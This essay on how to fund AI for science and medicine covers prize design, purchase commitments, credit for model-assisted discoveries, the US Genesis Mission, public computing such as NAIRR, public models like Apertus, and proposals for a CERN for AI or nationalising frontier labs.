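In 2026, AI solved two of the mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's system settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The institute has not yet paid for either solution. According to TVP World, its rules require a solution to appear in an approved academic outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize.

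The money probably wasn't what attracted companies this large. The prizes may still have influenced the laboratories by making the problems famous, which made solving one a good way to show what a model could do. A funder could get some of the same effect in medicine by publishing a short list of important, well-defined problems. This would cost almost nothing, but clinical trials would still need funding.

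Small prizes can attract small teams. The Vesuvius Challenge pays people to read papyrus scrolls that were burnt and buried when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79. Contestants use AI to find traces of ink in X-ray scans, because the scrolls would crumble if anyone unrolled them. In May 2025, two researchers in Germany won $60,000 for finding the title of a sealed scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus. The task suits a prize well because the scans are public, the computing is affordable, and scholars of Greek can check the answer.

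In August 2025, the Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative, which Bill Gates supports, announced a $1 million prize for an AI agent that can help with Alzheimer's research. Judges choose the most promising entry, so the organizers don't have to define a result in advance, but a team can win with a tool that never leads to a treatment.

The closest equivalent in climate technology is Frontier, the carbon-removal coalition that Anthropic joined. Stripe, Alphabet and other companies started it in 2022 with $925 million to spend by 2030, mostly through contracts that pay suppliers once they have removed the carbon. A company that used AI to design a better absorbent material could compete for those contracts without any special rule for AI.

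### Writing a target that can't be met on paper

If a prize's target is badly written, the funder can end up paying for a useless result. Suppose a funder offers $10 million for software that predicts with 90 per cent accuracy whether a drug candidate is toxic. If 90 per cent of the candidates in the test are safe, a program that labels every candidate safe will win. The funder could also require the software to catch most of the toxic candidates, but a model might do that only for molecules similar to those in its training data. Secret test data from new experiments would help, as they do in the protein-structure contest that AlphaFold won.

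The Riemann proof raises a similar problem. A computer has verified it, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the principles behind the prize concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". If the institute had promised $1 million for any computer-verified proof, it would have to pay now, before mathematicians had gained the understanding it wanted. Its slow procedure protects that aim, but a two-year wait would be hard for a company that needed the money to pay staff.

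The pneumococcal scheme set written minimum standards for a vaccine, and an independent committee checked each product against them. Countries also had to pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues argue that requiring buyers to pay part of the price is an important test for products that are still far from the market, because buyers may reject something that meets the specification but doesn't suit them. For example, a malaria vaccine that had to be stored at minus 70 degrees might do well in a trial but be useless to a village clinic without a special freezer.

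Purchases are a less reliable test of a product's value when buyers can't pay or have the wrong incentives. A utility that earns its return by building power lines may refuse software that would save its customers money, even if a funder covers half the price. In such cases, the funder would do better to pay for a measured result, such as extra power carried over existing lines.

Targets closer to what people need usually take longer to reach. Early payments cost less but may reward work that never helps anyone. For a drug, it probably makes sense to pay a small part of the money early and keep most of it until the drug is approved and used.

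The prize amount is also hard to set because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. A prize that seems barely sufficient today could be far too generous by the time someone wins it. This is a serious problem for prizes in mathematics or software, but it matters less for drugs because most of their cost is in trials.

Companies may also influence the choice of target. Kremer and colleagues note that firms with a product close to market have more reason to lobby than firms with an early idea, and may try to get specifications that favour their own approach. Politicians also tend to prefer targets that will be reached while they are in office. The economists suggest launching several commitments together, including some with goals that can be met quickly and others with long-term goals.

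### Who gets the money when a general-purpose model helped

Suppose a university group uses a commercial AI model to find an antibiotic, a contractor tests it on animals, and a drug company takes it through human trials. The simplest rule is for the funder to pay the company that delivers the approved drug and let that company pay everyone else by contract. The funder then doesn't have to decide how much the model contributed to the discovery.

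But this rule may do little to change what an AI laboratory works on. If the researchers spent $20 million on using the model, the laboratory would earn that amount even if the drug failed, and it is less than 1 per cent of a $3 billion payment. The promise of the payment would bring drug companies and biologists to the problem, which might be enough. The laboratory would need a share of the final payment to have a reason to commit its own chips and staff. It could negotiate a share in return for cheaper access to its model, or run the project itself and hire the drug company.

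Contracts also leave out people who contributed without knowing it. After OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* described a dispute over whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians working on a similar breakthrough. An AI-designed drug would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the model might have learned from thousands of published experiments.

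If scientists expect a company to collect the reward for their work, they may stop sharing unfinished results and data, which would slow everyone down. That gives a funder a reason to get involved in disputes over who gets paid, though it might reasonably leave them to others because patients benefit from a cure either way. A funder could require winners to disclose the data and earlier work they used, and reserve perhaps a tenth of the payment for the people who produced them. Deciding who deserved that tenth would be slow and contentious, particularly if the developer couldn't trace what the model had learned from whom.

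Pull funding also favours developers that can afford to wait for payment. Anthropic could spend $1 billion on antibiotics and be paid ten years later. A university group with a better idea would need a rich partner or a funder willing to pay before there were results.

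## Public grants, public computing and public laboratories

A university group that can't wait ten years for a prize needs funding as its costs arise. Governments have long funded science this way, and with AI they can also lend researchers computing power, build models themselves, or own a laboratory that competes at the frontier. A state that takes on more of the work has more say over which projects go ahead, but it also has to spend more before it learns whether it chose well.

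### Research grants under the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The US Department of Energy leads the mission. Its 17 national laboratories have large supercomputers and decades of experimental data.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis Mission. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 bigger awards, totaling $159 million, and six smaller ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards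 to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

One of the October awards will help the University of California San Diego expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that scientists can train models on it. Companies rarely pay for shared data like this. Another award goes to Commonwealth Fusion Systems for a detailed simulation of SPARC, its fusion machine. This award is harder to defend as support for neglected work, because Commonwealth already has private investors.

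The mission also covers medicine. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, including the causes of childhood cancers and new uses for existing drugs. The search for new uses suits a public programme, though the trials will still need funding.

It is too early to judge the results, since the Department of Energy chose most of the teams less than five months ago. Critics already have a reasonable complaint that the mission lacks focus, because the department started with 26 goals. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the executive order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal.

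It is also unclear how much of the money is new. More than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion, but Scientific American (2026) reports that this comes out of the budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Meanwhile, total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. IFP found that most of the Department of Energy's early Genesis money also came from its ordinary budget, although a 2025 law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for nuclear security. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, thinks the department is labelling all of its money as Genesis funding. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

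The administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion in 2027, according to the department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Moving a grant from ordinary chemistry to AI-assisted chemistry adds social value only if the new project is better than the old one, and some fields don't yet have the data or instruments for AI to be much use.

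Both chambers of Congress rejected the Genesis Mission's request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work in three Department of Energy offices. The department is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December.

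### Lending computing power

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing resources they would otherwise have to buy. Applicants estimate how much their project needs, and successful ones get time on public supercomputers or credits from companies.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF, which runs the programme, counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which will run a single website for applications and help people use the machines. These counts of people served are a weak measure of results, because a team that trained a useful model on medical scans and a class that practised on rented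 chips both add to the total.

*The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, offers an early estimate that the pilot's capacity was roughly equal to 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. AI projects had about 3.3 million hours of processor or machine time to share, a substantial resource for specialised science. Outside researchers used about 50,000 processor-hours to train OpenFold, their copy of AlphaFold 2, so the pool could have covered some 66 such runs, though the processors differ.

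Britain's equivalent, the AI Research Resource, relies mainly on Isambard-AI in Bristol, a £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. It opened fully in July 2025, and its early users included teams working on skin cancer and on disease in dairy cows. The government aims to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

The European Union has a larger network. By late 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that help researchers and small companies use AI. JUPITER, a €500 million machine at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the type used in Bristol. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. It expects private investors to supply much of the money, so some of that capacity will presumably go to paying customers.

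Researchers want more public computing than they can get. At Pawsey, an Australian public centre, government and university partners asked for 1.4 times the available graphics processor capacity, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. But people ask for more of something when it is free, so the excess demand would be better evidence of a shortage if the centres also published what the rejected projects would have done.

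Lending computing power removes only one obstacle to useful work. It lets a biologist with no paying customers train a model, but she still needs a salary, data and a laboratory. Someone who already has those can do a great deal with a few thousand hours of borrowed computing time.

### Models built with public money

In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, the public model that Schneier and Sanders present as an alternative to commercial AI. Its two versions have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the model, the code and the recipe for the training data, so anyone can check how they made it or run a copy. Swisscom, the national telephone company, offers it to business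 customers.

The larger version needed about 6 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on 4,096 of the more than 10,000 advanced chips in the public Alps supercomputer. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that computing would cost $15 million. The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which involves over 800 researchers, has about 20 million Swiss francs in grants for 2025 to 2028, in addition to its computing time.

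Apertus scored about as well as open models that companies had released in 2024. That was respectable for its budget, and the model was good enough for a lot of translation, summarising and research on how language models work. But it was well behind the best commercial models of its time, and a scientist who wanted help with a difficult proof would have chosen one of those.

The American pilot did not allocate enough computing to AI projects to train even Apertus. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token. The larger Apertus model would therefore have needed 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. CSET estimated that the pilot's AI projects were allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, roughly half that amount.

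The United States is now paying for public models as well. NSF is spending $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, on open models for biology, materials science and similar fields, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI is building. The Department of Energy has its own consortium for scientific models. A modest budget can be enough for models like these because they have to be good at only a few things that scientists need, and don't have to beat ChatGPT at everyday tasks.

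### Public and private spending

Dubach writes in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, an essay on the misallocation of AI investment, that the $320 million for the first Genesis round is less than Meta spends on AI infrastructure in a week. The $320 million figure is consistent with the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), which announced "over $320 million" for a shared computing platform, new models, 14 robotics projects and 37 smaller awards. Meta's reported capital spending for 2025 was about $198 million a day, so $320 million would have covered less than two days of it, though not all of that spending was on AI.

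However, the first round is now a poor measure of the programme because it amounts to only about 6 per cent of what federal agencies have since committed. In another comparison, Dubach wrongly puts the entire federal science budget at $3.3 billion a year, when the Office of Science alone has more than twice that.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Genesis awards | Over $320 million | Announced December 2025 |
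| Genesis commitments from all federal agencies | Over $5 billion | More than one budget year |
| Everything the Office of Science does | $8.25 billion | 2026 |
| Everything NSF does | $8.75 billion | 2026 |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta's capital spending | $72 billion | 2025 |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $91 billion | 2025 |

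These amounts come from governments' budgets and announcements and from companies' published accounts, and they cover different kinds of spending. Meta's and Alphabet's spending goes largely on data centres that serve customers and earn the money back. The Office of Science also pays for particle accelerators, and NSF for fieldwork and teaching. The table therefore doesn't show how much science the public is missing.

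The table is more useful for judging what a public budget can buy. For example, $320 million would pay for about 1,600 AlphaFold 2 training runs at $200,000 each, or three days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure.

### Collective ownership and a CERN for AI

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that Hassabis took as his model, belongs to 25 member states. Together they contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, each in proportion to its national income. No member could easily have afforded the Large Hadron Collider alone, and physicists from every member state can use it.

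O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for running AI this way in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that researchers can't expect to align AI with human values in an economy aligned with endless growth. They would turn the core laboratories into nonprofits with collective ownership and separate all research from the profit motive. Because AI affects everyone, not just the companies' employees, they also see a strong argument for national ownership or an international institution like CERN. They want these bodies to aim for enough of several things, such as health, education and a stable climate, instead of maximising any one.

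The proposal for publicly funded laboratories would completely remove commercial considerations from the choice of projects, which none of the milder remedies does. A laboratory with a public budget could work on antibiotics instead of coding tools without having to justify the financial loss to shareholders.

O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that nonprofit and democratically owned firms serve people's real needs better, but this research gives their conclusion limited support, because few such firms have ever had to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it found that it could not raise that much. Worker ownership alone would not be enough either, because employees who own shares still have a reason to want more sales, as Anthropic's employees do with their large stake in the company. A cooperative would have to limit what members could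 gain from selling the business, as well as give them votes.

The paper also contains an argument against expecting much from redirected AI. It says that the technologies needed to address climate change already exist and that the barriers are social, economic and political. If so, a public laboratory could design excellent grid software that utilities still refuse to buy. The argument applies better to energy than to medicine, where most of the diseases in question still have no cure.

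European politicians have promised a "CERN for AI" for several years. The European Commission launched RAISE in November 2025, but it is a €107 million pilot that links existing research groups. A 2025 blueprint by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a full institution would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, which is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a year.

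A public laboratory could either compete with the companies or replace them. If it competed, the commercial race would continue, and the laboratory might have to join it to keep its staff. Replacing the companies would end the race, at least officially. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed doing this with a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The United States and China would have to give up their own laboratories and trust each other's inspectors.

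Cooperation was easier in particle physics than it would be in frontier AI, because no company was trying to sell discoveries from a rival collider. A collider also stays useful for decades, while a frontier model loses its lead within months. CERN's founding agreement bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. A similar laboratory for protein structures or clinical data could meet both conditions, but a frontier AI laboratory that published everything would give anyone access to its most dangerous capabilities. If it kept some results secret, it would have to decide which governments could see them.

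### Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic

A government could instead take over laboratories that already exist. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders proposed that the US do this if the two companies fail financially. They thought such a failure quite possible because frontier models are expensive and go out of date within months, the leading ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse.

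Their plan would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and rules on how much it could charge and invest. The public laboratories would carry no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit. Executives and investors would get no large exit payouts, and pay would follow civil service scales.

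The companies have not met the condition. Three months after the essay appeared, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and private investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. These valuations weaken the prediction behind the plan, since investors who doubted that Anthropic could ever earn a return would not have bought its shares at that price. They don't refute the plan itself, which was for a crash that might come later.

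Without a crash, nationalisation would be very expensive because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At those two valuations, the companies would cost about $2.35 trillion, not counting any further spending on chips. That is nearly 12 times the $200 billion federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite.

A crash would make the shares cheap, but the laboratory would still be expensive to run. In a bankruptcy, a buyer can often take the assets it wants and leave behind contracts such as Anthropic's huge commitments to suppliers. If the government did that, it would own the current models but have nowhere to train the next ones. It could sign new contracts at lower prices, since a crash would presumably leave data centres half empty. Even so, someone would have to find billions of dollars every quarter, just after investors had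 decided the business wasn't worth it.

Britain's nationalisation of Rolls-Royce's aircraft-engine business in 1971 is a fairly encouraging precedent. The cost of developing a new engine had bankrupted the company. The engine became a great success, and the government sold the company in 1987. But an engine design can earn money for decades, which gave the state time to recover its investment.

Some readers of Schneier's blog replied that a bailout was unnecessary because another buyer would buy what was left of the companies. This is a good objection to rescuing the companies for the sake of their products, but a weaker one to public ownership, because the most likely buyers, such as Google or Microsoft, would run the laboratories for profit again.

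The essay also mentions a halfway measure that others have proposed, in which the government takes a share of the companies' stock for a public wealth fund. Taxpayers would receive part of the profits, but the government would also gain a reason to want those profits to be high, so the plan would do little for projects that lose money.

### Pay, speed and politics

American civil servants on the main pay scale earn at most a little under $200,000 a year. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an average of about $44 million each, so most could earn more from another employer, or from their investments in retirement, than from a nationalised laboratory. Schneier and Sanders answer that people who dislike public pay can go elsewhere, if private laboratories can still afford them. Fewer laboratories could after a general crash, but Google and Meta make their money from advertising and would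 probably keep hiring.

The national laboratories that the plan takes as its model have solved part of this problem. Contractors run 16 of the 17, so most of their staff aren't civil servants and can earn more. A contractor could run a public AI laboratory too, but it would still pay far less than Anthropic and would have to attract people who care more about the work than about pay. There are enough such people to run CERN and to build Apertus, but hardly anyone knows whether there are enough to keep a public laboratory at the frontier.

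Public programmes can take years to start. An American task force began planning the NAIRR in 2020 and the pilot opened in 2024, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). Its permanent operations centre came two years later. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. By contrast, the Genesis Mission chose 278 projects within eight months of an executive order, mainly because it could use laboratories, supercomputers and grant officers that the government already had. Governments seem able to fund researchers and lend them computers fairly quickly, but setting up a new institution takes much longer. A frontier laboratory that fell two years behind would be of little use to anyone who needed the best model.

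Political control is probably the most serious objection, at least in the United States, because a ten-year search for an antibiotic could easily span three presidencies. The president asked Congress for $4 billion for NSF in 2027, less than half its current budget, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The administration had also recently removed the National Science Board, which oversees the agency. The Biden administration's plan for AI in science never got past the planning stage, and the Trump administration started its own.

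Public ownership would make a model answerable to voters, as Schneier and Sanders hope, but only through the government in power. A government that owned the country's most popular chatbot could influence its answers before an election. Several readers of their essay said they would not trust the current administration with that power, and one said he would not trust any administration. Publishing the model, as the Swiss did, offers some protection because outsiders can compare versions and keep using an old one. Long-term budgets and an independent board would also help, though what happened to NSF's board suggests that formal independence may not last.

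Public funding also doesn't guarantee work on medicine and energy, because governments have military priorities. Three of the 18 Genesis challenges concern weapons or nuclear materials. The Defense Department is on track to commit more than $1.5 billion to the mission, according to the American Institute of Physics. If that counts towards the $5 billion total, the military supplies about 30 per cent of it. Some military research has enormous civilian value, as the internet did. But critics who object to using chips for office software may object just as much to using them to design warhead components.

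These objections are weak when applied to grants and shared computers. A cancelled grant harms one project, and other funders can support that project if it is good. But when a state puts most of its money into a single laboratory, one bad appointment or budget can damage everything the laboratory does.

### Whether public science needs its own frontier model

A government with $10 billion a year for AI in science could pay for about a quarter of one frontier laboratory's computing, which costs about $40 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. It could instead spend $1 billion on access to commercial models, $1 billion on public computers and specialised models, and $8 billion on data, experiments and trials. At the earlier illustrative cost of $100 million to test a drug candidate, $8 billion would be enough to test 80 candidates a year, and about eight would succeed at current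 failure rates.

Falling prices strengthen the case for buying, since a model that only a rich laboratory can afford this year will probably be cheap before a public rival could be ready. Data keep their value much longer than models do. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold. Britain is paying up to £8 million for OpenBind, a similar project that aims to measure how some 500,000 drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Any company or university will be able to train on the results. When officials can define the result they want but not how to reach it, they could spend part of the money on a purchase commitment.

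The Genesis Mission already relies on companies for its most powerful models. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that partners had pledged more than $800 million in computing, model access and other support by July, and Wilkinson put the total at $2.5 billion in November. In *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Wilkinson (2026) reported that the donors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's first pledge was $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. If companies value these gifts at the prices customers pay, the gifts cost them much less than the stated value. Thousands of scientists also learn to use the donors' products. IFP warns that these partnerships should give public scientists access to private resources, not just pass public data and expertise to industry.

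Scientists have good reasons to want a model that no company controls. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat an experiment that used it. Hospitals and weapons laboratories may not be allowed to send their records to an outside server. A researcher may also need to retrain a model on unusual data or examine how it reached an answer. All of these needs call for a good model that scientists can keep and alter, and Apertus and the NSF-funded models are attempts to supply one. Such a model is much cheaper than the best model in the world.

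Buying access doesn't work if the best models aren't for sale, as with the one that produced OpenAI's mathematical results. If laboratories kept their strongest systems for their own research, public scientists would fall behind in every field where those systems made a large difference. A government would then have to bargain for access, perhaps in return for data or building permits, or require it by law. Either would be far cheaper than building a rival laboratory. A public frontier laboratory would be worth its cost mainly if bargaining and legislation failed, but a government might want to train some of the necessary staff well before it knew whether they would.
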